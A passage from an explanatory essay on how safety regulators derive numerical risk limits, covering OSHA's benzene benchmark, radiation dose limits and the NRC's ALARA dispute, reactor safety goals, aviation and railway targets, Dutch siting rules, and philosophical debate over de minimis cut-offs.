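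American regulators also use 1 in 1,000 for workers, but they took the figure from an example in a court opinion. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had tried to cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. As Callahan and Sexton explain, OSHA reduced carcinogens as far as technology allowed, without assessing whether the existing concentrations posed a significant risk. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit for that reason. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main opinion, a *plurality* opinion, meaning that fewer than five of the nine justices joined it.

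Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from one drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be a "significant" risk. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant. He left OSHA to decide where between these two examples a risk becomes significant.

The stated risks in the two examples differ by a factor of a million, but the first is for a single drink and the second is for a habit. Somebody who drinks water five times a day for 70 years takes about 128,000 drinks, for a total risk of about 1 in 8,000. Over a lifetime, the "clearly" insignificant risk is therefore only about eight times smaller than the significant one.

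OSHA took the second example as its benchmark and has treated a 1 in 1,000 risk of death as significant ever since. Stevens had not said over what period, but the law tells OSHA to protect employees who are exposed for their whole working lives, and OSHA assumes that a working life lasts 45 years. Spread evenly, the benchmark is

1/1,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 0.000022, or about 2.2 in 100,000 per year.

The British limit is 1 in 1,000 per year, so it is 45 times higher. A worker who spent 45 years at that limit would have about a 1 in 23 chance of dying from the job.

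The two figures also have different legal effects. The British figure is the maximum risk allowed, whereas OSHA may regulate a risk above the American figure but need not bring it below that figure if industry can't manage it. When OSHA reissued its benzene limit in 1987, it estimated that 45 years of exposure at the old limit would kill 95 in 1,000 workers through leukaemia, and that the new limit would reduce this to about 10. The remaining risk was still ten times OSHA's benchmark of 1 in 1,000, so the benchmark can understate the risk that American workers actually face. The remaining risk was about 1 in 4,500 per year, which HSE would have allowed under ALARP.

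### Radiation doses

The limits on radiation at work were originally based on a comparison with other jobs, but they later lost that justification. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, recommends dose limits that most countries adopt in some form. It states them in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that accounts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. People in Britain receive about 2 mSv a year from natural sources.

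In 1977 ICRP recommended a limit of 50 mSv a year for workers. It argued that radiation work should be about as safe as work in industries with high safety standards, which it defined as those where no more than 1 in 10,000 workers died from the job each year. By its estimate at the time, a dose of 50 mSv gave a worker about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal cancer, five times the maximum for a safe industry. But the average radiation worker received only about a tenth of the limit, so ICRP could still argue that the average worker was as safe as workers in those industries.

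The estimate of harm then rose, largely because of new evidence from survivors of the atomic bombs. By 1992 HSE was using a risk of fatal cancer of 5 in 100,000 for every millisievert, five times the figure behind the 1977 limit. With the newer estimate, the doses convert like this:

| Dose per year | Chance of fatal cancer from one year's dose | Where the dose appears |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mSv | 1 in 400 | ICRP's 1977 limit for workers, still the US limit |
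| 20 mSv | 1 in 1,000 | ICRP's limit for workers since 1990, as a five-year average |
| 1 mSv | 1 in 20,000 | Average for British nuclear workers around 1992 |

ICRP cut its limit to 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. It also stopped relying on comparisons with safe industries, because their death rates differed between countries and changed over time, and an industry's average is a poor guide to how much risk one person may bear. ICRP instead judged the harm itself. It estimated what several yearly doses would do to a worker over a whole career, including the chance of death and the years of life lost, and chose the dose it judged just short of unacceptable. That dose, 20 mSv, happens to match HSE's 1 in 1,000.

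The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had been preparing rules based on the 1977 recommendations, and it declined to adopt the cut when it issued them in 1991. Its limit for workers is still 50 mSv a year (5 rem in older units). According to the NRC, the 1991 limit made a worker's risk of dying from radiation roughly equal to the risk of death in other industries. That can only be true of workers who receive a small part of the limit. A year at the full limit carries two and a half times the risk at HSE's intolerable limit for workers, and over 100 times the risk at OSHA's benchmark for chemicals.

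### The disputes over ALARA and ALARP

Such a high limit does little harm as long as hardly anybody gets near it, and one reason few people do is the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). The NRC now proposes to remove that duty and keep the limit. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. Fortune (2026) connects the change to Trump's aim of quadrupling nuclear energy production as data centres and AI increase demand for electricity.

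Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, reports that the NRC kept the model because it found no alternative with enough scientific support to regulate by. The agency also considered replacing the system with a simple pass-or-fail limit but decided that the evidence did not support one. It cites an analysis which concluded that if a harmless dose exists, it is no higher than 1 rem. The limit for workers is five times that, so the agency can't claim that a worker exposed to just under the limit is unharmed.

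The NRC objects that ALARA doesn't make clear when to stop reducing doses. The word "reasonably" was supposed to balance each reduction against its cost, but the NRC thinks companies and inspectors came to expect every available reduction, however small. In Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh says, for example, that designers of new reactors can't tell how much shielding will count as reasonable, because two people may disagree about it.

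The proposal would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which set doses trigger set precautions. As Zhang describes it, a company would have to train workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those who may receive more than 0.5 rem. It could refuse further precautions that cost too much, and the NRC gives $5,200 per rem avoided as an example of a reasonable threshold. By HSE's estimate of the cancer risk, avoiding one death means avoiding 2,000 rem across the workforce, so this threshold equals about $10 million per death avoided. ALARA leaves the threshold to each company, and the NRC says that companies' thresholds have generally been much higher than its own. The change would therefore make the rule clearer and probably let some doses rise.

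The NRC's proposal keeps the basic annual dose limits but makes them more flexible. Nieh's statement in the NRC press release that "our radiation dose limits remain unchanged" is therefore true only of the basic annual numbers. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains that a company could let a worker receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if the worker had received less than the limit in earlier years. Companies could also apply, case by case, for higher limits for members of the public. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that the dose limits for radioactive discharges would rise.

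The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, says that there is no technical or practical basis for the change. The NRC's position has moved. In 2021 it refused petitions to drop ALARA, explaining that the rule required only reasonable efforts, not the lowest possible dose. It now says that this description is still correct but that practice has drifted away from it. In its draft analysis, the NRC estimates that the change would save industry about $9.5 million a year, which is very little for a rule that it says stifles innovation. That figure may leave out some of the benefits it hopes for, such as cheaper designs for new reactors, because it could not quantify all of them.

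The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors, had already dropped ALARA by January 2026, and Pillsbury notes that it adopted no direct replacement. The NRC took comments on its proposal until 31 August. A few days before the deadline, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) still described the end of ALARA as a possibility. ASNT, a society for materials testers, who often use radiation in their work, expects that a final rule could take effect in early 2027.

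Britain has had a milder version of the same argument. In 2025 the government set up a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton. The taskforce reported in November that excessive caution was making nuclear projects slower and more expensive. It called for clearer guidance on which risks are tolerable and when a company has done enough under ALARP. The government accepted the recommendations in principle and promised a plan to carry them out.

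Unlike American ALARA, the British scheme already sets a level at which efforts to reduce risk can stop, one in a million per year. For radiation, that risk corresponds to a dose of only 0.02 mSv, about a hundredth of what people receive from natural sources. The average British nuclear worker in 1992 received 50 times that 0.02 mSv, so a clearer rule about the lower limit would have settled few of the arguments over workers' doses.

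## How were nuclear, rail and aviation targets derived from existing death rates?

HSE based its limit for workers on the risks that miners and roofers already ran, but it had no formula for deriving one from the other. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a formula since 1986. Its goal is that living near a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a person's existing risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their existing risk of dying of cancer. Aviation regulators, railway engineers and the Dutch government set their targets in much the same way, as a fraction of an existing rate of accidents or deaths.

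### Reactors

The first American targets for reactor accidents were fixed numbers. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) recounts that in 1973 the staff of the NRC's predecessor suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. A serious accident meant one that exposed people to more than 25 rem, a dose that by HSE's estimate gives a person about a 1 in 80 chance of a fatal cancer. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, offered Congress a much looser criterion. It applied the same number to a far worse event, an accident with consequences like the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner.

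After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the committee urged the NRC to set numerical goals, and in October 1980 it proposed a trial set. For each risk it gave a limit that no plant should exceed and a lower figure to aim for. It based the figures for cancer deaths across the whole population on coal, nuclear power's main competitor. By the estimate it used, pollution from a coal-fired plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which is a little more than a large plant generates in a year. The committee set the limit for a nuclear plant at 10 deaths for the same amount of electricity, the bottom of the range for coal, and the lower figure at 2. Using the top of the range would have made the limit 20 times looser, so the result depended heavily on how the committee handled a poorly known baseline.

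The committee made its limits for early deaths, which follow soon after an accident, five times lower than its limits for cancers that appear years later. It also gave extra weight to disasters by raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. A hundred accidents that kill one person each count as 100 deaths under this formula, while one accident that kills 100 people counts as

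100^1.2 ≈ 251 deaths.

Rival proposals had different starting points. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 for the most exposed neighbour, which it thought would not be a significant increase. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, about the risk of routine living, and a design target of about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards. Two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, started from the number of accidents to expect over the whole life of the American nuclear programme. They wanted plants to prevent public injury in any event with an even chance of happening at least once in that time, which they put at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. This implies a programme of about 7,000 reactor-years, such as 175 reactors running for 40 years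 each, and a bigger programme would have needed a lower frequency.

The NRC's commissioners proposed the 0.1% fraction in February 1982, after two public workshops. They tried it out from 1983 and adopted it in August 1986. Their broader aim was for nuclear power to add no "significant" risk to people's lives, and they thought 0.1% low enough that a plant's neighbours would have "no special concern" about living there. They added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters had wanted 1%. The commissioners could not have worked out from their reasoning exactly where between the two figures neighbours start to worry, and they evidently preferred to be cautious.

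To turn the percentages into numbers, take the death rates in use at the time. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer:

accidents: 0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million per year

cancer: 0.001 × 2/1,000 = 2 in a million per year

The cancer figure is four times higher only because cancer killed four times as many people. The committee had deliberately set stricter limits for early deaths, and the commissioners' limits had nearly the same gap, though they didn't intend it.

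The first goal applies to the average person within a mile of the site boundary. The second, for cancer, applies to the population within 10 miles, where the 1983 version had used 50. The shorter distance makes the goal stricter, because counting people 40 miles away, who would receive little radiation, would lower the average. Both goals limit individual risk, so the number of deaths they permit rises with the population. A plant at the cancer limit would cause an average of one death every five years with 100,000 people nearby, and two a year with a million.

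The goals also omit some harms that a death rate can't easily measure. The commissioners left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material in 1983 because they had no basis for measuring those risks. The advisory committee had discussed the loss of farmland or a major aquifer in 1980 but found no sound rationale for a limit. This omission has looked more serious since the 2011 accident at Fukushima, which forced more than 100,000 people from their homes although radiation killed very few, if any. A plant could have an accident like that and still score well on the NRC's two measures.

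### Core damage and large releases

The safety goals allow too few deaths for anyone to check them by counting. If 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant, the accident goal allows one death every 2,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the risk with a *probabilistic risk assessment*. They trace each chain of failures from its start, such as a broken pump or an earthquake, to the deaths it might cause, and add up the probabilities. The last steps are especially uncertain because they depend on the weather, the evacuation and how much radioactive material escapes.

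The NRC's staff usually stop the calculation earlier and use a *proxy*, an event that comes before any deaths. One proxy is damage to the reactor core, which should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Another is a large early release, a big escape of radioactive material before the neighbours have had time to leave, which should happen less than once in 100,000 years. Dividing each safety goal by its proxy gives the chance of death that the proxy can tolerate:

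accidents: (5 in 10 million) ÷ (1 in 100,000) = 1 in 20

cancer: (2 in a million) ÷ (1 in 10,000) = 1 in 50

A plant that just meets the figure for releases also meets the accident goal if such a release would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of killing the average person within a mile. A plant that just meets the figure for core damage also meets the cancer goal if that damage would have at most a 1 in 50 chance of causing a fatal cancer in the average person within 10 miles. NRC staff have estimated that both chances are below these limits for ordinary American reactors, so for those reactors the proxies are somewhat stricter than the goals.

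The core damage figure came before the goals based on death rates, and it owes more to what the industry could afford and what engineers could prove than to how often Americans die. The advisory committee and the Atomic Industrial Forum were both using 1 in 10,000 before the commissioners proposed their 0.1%. The Forum wanted an accident as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than once in several decades across all the country's reactors, partly to limit the economic damage. The committee doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with confidence, given the possibility of earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures.

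The figure for releases has a messier history. In 1986 the commissioners suggested that a large release should happen less than once in a million years of operation and asked their staff to study the idea. The next year the committee recommended that, as a minimum, the building around the reactor should prevent a large release in nine out of ten core melts. Combined with the core damage figure, that gives

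1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000 per year,

which is ten times looser than the commissioners' suggestion. The committee recognised that the two did not follow simply from each other. The staff spent years trying to define a "large" release and gave up in 1993, and the looser figure, for early releases only, became the one that they used.

### Death rates changed, and the numbers stayed

The commissioners wrote the safety goals as percentages of existing death rates, so they are baseline-relative limits. In practice, though, engineers work with fixed numbers, 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million.

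The accident rate has changed a lot in both directions. According to the US government's death statistics, accidents killed about 34 in 100,000 Americans in 1992 and about 68 in 100,000 in 2022. Recalculating the goal would have given 3.4 in 10 million in 1992 and 6.8 in 10 million in 2022. Most of the increase came from drug overdoses, which are counted as accidental poisoning. It would be strange to let reactors become twice as dangerous because more people were dying of overdoses, which is a fairly good argument for leaving the number alone. The cancer figure would hardly have changed. Americans of any given age are now much less likely to die of cancer than in 1986, but there are more old people, so the overall rate is still a little under 2 in 1,000.

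The NRC has considered rewriting the goals. Callan (1998), in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, asked the commissioners to approve changes to align the statement with current practice and clarify the role of the goals. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, recommended a revised version. But in March 2026, while answering comments on a new rule, the NRC was still referring companies to the 1986 goals. One commenter had complained that it was unclear how the figures of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million were derived. The NRC (2026) replied, correctly, that the history was "well documented", but it did not show the multiplication that produces the figures.

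### What the 2026 rule did with the goals

The new rule is called Part 53, after its place in the federal regulations. Older rules assume a reactor cooled by ordinary water. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a rule that would suit any design. The NRC published it as *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) on 30 March, and it took effect on 29 April.

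*Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) explains that the NRC had always used the safety goals to inform its decisions and never as a formal requirement. From 2020, NRC staff drafted versions of Part 53 that would have required every applicant to prove that its plant met the two health goals. White's organisation, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, and the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute objected that this would force companies to carry out a detailed probabilistic risk assessment even if a simpler method could show that a design was safe. The staff kept the requirement, but all four commissioners who voted on the draft rejected the requirement. Commissioner Wright, one of the four, wanted each applicant to propose its own measure of risk, which could be the health goals, the core damage figure or something new.

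The final rule follows that approach. Designers must analyse a standard set of accidents under stricter rules, and section 53.220, in eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, covers the others. It requires the company to include a comprehensive measure of risk in its analysis of them. It does not require the company to use 0.1%, 5 in 10 million or 2 in a million. In its explanation of the rule, the NRC mentions the health goals as one acceptable approach and leaves companies free to propose others. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported officials as saying that a proposal about health objectives had changed, but the important change came in 2024, when the commissioners rejected the staff's draft. The version the NRC released for public comment later that year already treated the goals as optional.

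Commenters criticized this arrangement for several reasons. One wanted the health goals in the rule, arguing that leaving them out would put efficiency ahead of people's health. The Union of Concerned Scientists found the requirement subjective and doubted that it would keep new reactors as safe as existing ones. Another commenter wanted the whole section deleted, calling it an indirect attempt to keep the goals after the commissioners had told the staff to remove them. Another pointed out that the NRC had needed years of research and several layers of approval to develop its measures of risk, so a company could hardly develop one during a single application. That commenter expected applicants to use the health goals anyway.

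This last prediction seems likely to be right, at least for the first few applications. The NRC promised more guidance and published a draft for comment in August. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* describes the approaches its staff would accept. A company that uses a familiar number has less to argue about with the regulator. The 1986 goals may therefore continue to work as a standard, though they were never a legal limit.

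### One in a billion flight-hours

The aviation figure is the smallest of the well-known limits, and its derivation is the easiest to follow. European and American rules for large aircraft require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". Regulators give the number and explain how they reached it in the official guidance. British officials had developed this approach in the 1960s to decide how reliable an automatic landing system should be, and they later applied it to Concorde with French colleagues.

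The regulators began with accident records, which showed about one serious accident in every million hours of flight from operational causes and faults in the aircraft. Failures of the aircraft's systems, such as its controls or electrical power, caused about a tenth of these accidents. The regulators thought that a new design should be no worse than this, so all of its systems together should cause no more than

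1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1 serious accident in 10 million flight-hours.

A manufacturer could not tell whether it had met this target until it had analysed every system on the aircraft and added up the results. Different teams design the flight controls and the fuel system, and each needs a target of its own. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally:

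1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion flight-hours for each failure.

The guidance calls the assumption of a hundred failures arbitrary. An aircraft with 500 such failures, each at the limit, would have five times the intended accident rate. In practice many failures are far less likely than the limit, so the total may still meet the target. The rules also forbid designs in which a single fault, however unlikely, could cause a catastrophe, which gives some protection against errors in the arithmetic.

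The NRC chose its 0.1% to keep the added risk small, whereas aviation regulators measured the tenth in this calculation, which is the share of accidents that aircraft systems cause. They set the limit for the aircraft as a whole equal to the existing accident rate, so the one-in-a-billion target began as a requirement to be no worse than existing aircraft.

American guidance for small aircraft uses the same method with different inputs. Small planes with one engine had about one fatal accident in every 10,000 hours when flying in cloud or poor visibility, and systems again caused about a tenth of them. The Federal Aviation Administration assumed ten catastrophic failures instead of a hundred, since the aircraft are simpler:

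1/10,000 × 1/10 ÷ 10 = 1 in a million flight-hours for each failure.

The targets allow a failure that could kill everybody on board to be a thousand times more likely on a small private plane than on an airliner. A factor of 100 comes from small planes' worse accident record, and a factor of ten from their shorter list of possible failures. There are sensible reasons to be less strict with small planes, since they carry fewer people and expensive safety equipment might keep owners in older, more dangerous aircraft. But the method would have given small planes a looser limit even if their poor record had been entirely avoidable.

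Airliners have become much safer since regulators chose the number. Fatal accidents now happen at most about once in ten million flight-hours. If systems still caused a tenth of them, the same calculation would give a limit of one in 10 billion for each failure. Regulators have kept the limit at one in a billion, and other industries have adopted it. EU railway rules use it for technical failures that could lead directly to an accident with several deaths, although trains have a different accident record and there is no particular reason to assume they have a hundred possible catastrophic failures.

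### The death rate of schoolchildren

In rich countries, people are least likely to die between the ages of about 5 and 15, after the dangers of infancy and before they start to drive. Two European limits use this age group's death rate as their baseline. A risk that is small compared with a schoolchild's risk of death is even smaller compared with anyone else's.

The railway standard EN 50126 describes a principle called *minimum endogenous mortality*, which starts from the lowest natural death rate at any age. The standard puts this at 2 in 10,000 per year. It assumes that a person is exposed to at most about 20 technical systems, such as trains, lifts and power tools, and gives each of them an equal share:

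2/10,000 ÷ 20 = 1 in 100,000 per year.

A railway engineer still has to convert this to a limit for the equipment. If a commuter spends 500 hours a year on trains, the limit is 1 in 50 million per hour of travel, which the engineer can divide among the signals, brakes and doors. The standard also lowers the permitted risk for systems that could kill very many people in one accident.

The 20 serves the same purpose as the hundred failures in aviation. Nobody counted the systems in a typical person's life, and a passenger could easily use more than 20. The principle is also less cautious than it first appears, because although a single railway adds only 5% to the baseline, 20 systems that each used their full share would double it, adding 2 in 10,000.

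The Dutch government chose a stricter fraction for people who live near chemical plants and other dangerous sites. In a policy document of the late 1980s it put the yearly death risk of children aged about 10 to 14 at 1 in 10,000, and decided that one industrial site should add no more than 1% to it:

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a million per year.

The Netherlands allowed a risk of 1 in 100,000 for all such hazards together. In 2004 it made the one-in-a-million figure legally binding for new homes, schools and hospitals, so a local council may not approve a housing estate where a resident who stayed there all year would face a higher risk. HSE's broadly acceptable level is the same number, but the Dutch figure is a ceiling for those buildings, whereas under ALARP a British site may expose its neighbours to many times that risk.

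The 1% is a policy choice, and the Dutch chose a different percentage for flooding. Since 2017, their flood defences have had to keep the yearly risk of death by flooding to no more than 1 in 100,000 for everyone behind a dyke. This is ten times the limit for a chemical plant and equal to 10% of the same child's yearly risk of death. The government had to strengthen many miles of existing dykes to meet even that limit, whereas it can often keep new housing away from a chemical plant by building elsewhere.

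The results of these calculations depend on both the baseline and the fraction:

| Target | Baseline | Fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors, accidental death | 5 in 10,000 per year | 1/1,000 | 5 in 10 million per year |
| US reactors, cancer death | 2 in 1,000 per year | 1/1,000 | 2 in a million per year |
| Airliners, each catastrophic failure | 1 in a million flight-hours | 1/10 × 1/100 | 1 in a billion flight-hours |
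| Railways, minimum endogenous mortality | 2 in 10,000 per year | 1/20 | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Dutch industrial sites | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1/100 | 1 in a million per year |

The railway and Dutch limits differ by a factor of ten, although both are derived from the death rate of children of nearly the same age. Their estimates of that rate differ by a factor of two, and the fractions of it that they allow differ by a factor of five. With the NRC's fraction, the Dutch limit would have been 1 in 10 million.

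In each case somebody measured a baseline once, multiplied it by a fraction and kept the answer as a fixed limit. Western European children now die at a rate of about 1 in 10,000 per year or a little less, so the railway figure would be at least twice as strict if engineers recalculated it. There is a practical reason to keep limits fixed, though. An airliner takes years to design and may fly for 30 more, and its manufacturer needs to know at the start what it will have to prove at the end. The drawback is that a fixed limit gradually stops matching current death rates, and engineers who inherit it may not know that it was based on death rates at all.

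### A baseline that keeps moving

GAMAB, the French principle that a new system must be globally at least as good as existing ones, does not turn the existing death rate into a fixed limit. EN 50126 describes it alongside minimum endogenous mortality and ALARP, and lets railways choose among them. French law has required much the same of new metros, trams and other guided public transport since 2003.

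Suppose a city's existing metro kills two passengers in every 100 million journeys, one in collisions and one in falls from the platform (these figures are also invented). A new driverless line may kill no more than two in the same number of journeys. "Globally" means that the limit applies to the total, so the company may do worse on one hazard if it does better on another. It could accept 1.5 deaths from falls if its automatic controls cut deaths from collisions to 0.5. The limit equals the baseline, so nobody has to choose a fraction.

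Once the new line is running, it can serve as the comparison for the next one. If only one passenger dies per 100 million journeys on it, a later line has to match that rate, so the standard tightens automatically. Aviation regulators also began by requiring new designs to be no worse than old ones, but they converted that requirement into a fixed number, which does not tighten automatically.

GAMAB works less well when the existing system is bad or when there isn't one. A company that replaces an unusually dangerous line could meet the principle with a slightly less dangerous one, unless the regulator insists on comparing it with a better line elsewhere. The first system of its kind has no obvious predecessor, so the company and the regulator must first agree on what counts as equivalent.

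New reactor designs have this problem too. One commenter on Part 53 complained that the rule did not address whether one reactor is safer than another. The NRC replied that, under its long-standing policy, it judges each application independently and does not establish a reactor's safety "by comparison". It had good reason to avoid direct comparison, because some new designs use molten fuel, for which "core damage" may be impossible to define.

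## Does it matter that the numbers are arbitrary?

Almost every limit described so far contains a number that somebody simply chose, such as Mantel's 1 in 100 million, HSE's factor of ten between workers and the public, or the hundred possible catastrophic failures on an airliner. Critics object to such numbers on three grounds. Some say nobody had good reasons for picking them. Others say agencies took a number that made sense for one purpose and used it for another. The critics with the broadest objection, mostly philosophers and decision theorists, think no single cut-off could be right, however carefully chosen.

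### Picking a number without reasons

The philosopher Martin Peterson asks why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not a risk of 1.00001 in a million. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, agree with him that a specific number can only be a convention. But the minimum age of 35 for American presidents is also arbitrary, and that rule works well enough. Peterson himself thinks that the boundary of negligible risk is vague, but that people can still recognise risks that clearly fall on one side or the other.

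It matters more how wide a range the reasons leave open. FDA's reasons left room for any number between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. If 230 million people all faced the risk, about 23,000 of them would get cancer at the looser figure and two or three at the stricter one. HSE gave no reason for its factor of ten, but a factor of five or twenty would only have doubled or halved the public's limit. The complaint is therefore much more serious for the cancer figure, even though FDA explained itself better than HSE did. (That officials had forgotten FDA's reasons by the time Kelly telephoned them doesn't make the reasons bad.)

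Some writers have looked for a cut-off that nobody has to choose. One suggestion is to ignore an artificial risk if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that some artificial risks have no natural counterpart, and that natural risks can be serious, as with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground.

Another suggestion is to ignore a risk if nobody could detect the harm. The Swedish philosopher Hansson (2000) shows what is wrong with this in his talk *Seven Myths of Risk*. He imagines two chemicals, with 1,000 people exposed to each. The first gives five people a liver cancer that hardly anyone gets otherwise, so doctors can identify every victim. The second raises the number of lung cancers from 100 to 105. Chance alone often changes a count of that size by ten, so nobody would notice the increase. Both chemicals harm five people,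 but the rule would have us ignore only the second, because lung cancer was already common.

### Using a number for a new purpose

FDA wanted a risk limit that was practically zero. Econlib, an economics website, quotes Graham of Harvard as saying that nobody seriously proposed applying such a strict limit to "a hypothetical maximally exposed individual". But regulators of factory emissions did apply it to an imaginary person living within 200 metres of the plant. For some food additives, FDA applies a limit of one in a million to somebody who eats more of the additive than 90% of consumers. There are millions of such heavy eaters, whereas there may be nobody living that close to the plant.

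Turning a screening level into a target can also be expensive. A screening level that is too strict creates some extra work, but when the same number is the cleanup target at a toxic waste site, it may determine how many tonnes of soil workers have to dig up.

In a 1999 study of 150 Superfund sites, the economists Kip Viscusi and James Hamilton estimated that the clean-up at most sites would prevent less than a tenth of one case of cancer, at a cost of more than $100 million per case prevented. In the decisions that Travis and colleagues reviewed, agencies usually stopped at about $2 million per life saved, so the cost per case at most of these sites was at least 50 times higher. The best-spent 5% of the money would prevent over 99% of the cases.

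Some of this waste has causes other than the choice of number. Suppose 50 people live on a contaminated site and each has a 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk. That risk is at the loose end of EPA's range, yet a perfect clean-up would prevent only 0.005 cases. EPA's limit applies to the risk to one person, so it doesn't depend on how many people are exposed, and a looser limit would have the same fault. *Risk Within Reason*, an earlier article that Viscusi co-wrote, adds that people tend to spend extravagantly on reducing a risk when those who bear it don't share the cost. At a Superfund site, polluters and taxpayers pay, so the neighbours have little reason to ask for a cheaper remedy.

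### Can any cut-off be right?

In December 1980, two months after its advisory committee proposed trial safety goals, the NRC published *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report it had commissioned from psychologists and decision analysts. In the report and in a book the next year, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues argued that people accept options, which carry risks along with everything else, rather than risks by themselves. A driver may take a real risk to overtake a slow car, then wait until well after the bars close before driving home to avoid drunk drivers, because waiting is little trouble, so no single limit on acceptable risk fits both situations.

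In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) compares two people who live beside the same plant. One is a middle-aged employee who chose the house because it was cheap and close to work. The other is a child whose parents couldn't afford to leave when the plant arrived. A limit of one in a million treats them alike. Fischhoff would instead call a technology acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Applying this test would require finding out which trade-offs people would accept, and Fischhoff admits that nobody can interview everyone about everything. He also explains that regulators want a fixed level because it settles the argument about values once, when they set the limit. Their technical staff can then check compliance without making a political decision in every case.

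Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, looks for a moral theory that would support a cut-off and doesn't find one. Take a policy that might lead to some disaster with probability *p*. A decision-maker who wants the best results on average values the policy at

*p* × (value if the disaster happens) + (1 − *p*) × (value if it doesn't).

As *p* shrinks, the disaster counts for steadily less, and one in a million is not a special point in that decline. A cut-off there creates a sudden drop to zero. If the disaster would kill 1,000 people, a probability of 1.1 in a million counts as 0.0011 expected deaths, while a probability of 0.9 in a million counts as none.

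Adler, a law professor, rejects the rights-based argument that a tiny risk doesn't wrong anyone. In Adler's example, I play Russian roulette on you, for thrills, with a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If it explodes, I have surely wronged you. Ordinary risks differ because they bring benefits, but Adler argues that those benefits, rather than the size of the risks, should then determine whether they are acceptable.

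One of Adler's examples shows how. A polluting process kills ten more people a year than a cleaner one and saves $70 million. At $6 million per life, the deaths count as $60 million, so the benefit is only 7/6 of the harm. Anyone who thinks people have a right not to be killed will demand a much better ratio than that. Now divide both the savings and the risks by 100:

| | Highest risk to one person | Harm per year | Savings per year | Savings ÷ harm |
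|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original process | 1 in 10,000 | $60 million | $70 million | 1.17 |
| Risks and savings cut 100-fold | 1 in a million | $600,000 | $700,000 | 1.17 |
| Only the risks cut 100-fold | 1 in a million | $600,000 | $70 million | 117 |

The last two processes impose the same risk, so a one-in-a-million test would give both the same result, even though only the last one's risk is excusable.

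### The case for a convention

The practical case for a cut-off starts from the fact that real agencies, unlike the officials in Adler's argument so far, have limited time and brainpower. Whipple, in *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter based on a 1984 talk, points out that chemists had learned to detect some substances at a few parts per trillion, and that carcinogens had turned out to be fairly common, even in natural foods. An agency that had to decide about each of these substances separately would never finish. If it leaves the smallest risks alone, it can work on the larger ones, and companies know what to aim for. On this view, it hardly matters who thought of the number or why.

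Cyril Comar had put forward a scheme of this kind in *Science* in 1979. He would ignore most risks of death below about 1 in 100,000 per year, for the time being, and eliminate those above about 1 in 10,000 unless they brought overriding benefits. Risks in between deserved study. But Comar's first rule was to eliminate any risk, of whatever size, that brings no benefit or is easy to avoid. (Comar, Whipple and Starr all worked at the Electric Power Research Institute, and power companies had an obvious interest in a rule that excused small risks. The argument has to stand on its own merits either way.)

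Comar's first rule avoids the problem in one of Lundgren and Stefánsson's best examples. A committee must choose between two playground paints that are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the committee ignores that risk because it is below the cut-off, it must rate the paints as equally good. This is absurd, since the safer paint is at least as good in every situation and better in one. Under Comar's rule, the committee would buy the safer paint. HSE would want the same, since it expects cheap precautions even against broadly acceptable risks. The example therefore counts only against rules that ignore small risks completely, and Lundgren and Stefánsson direct it only at those.

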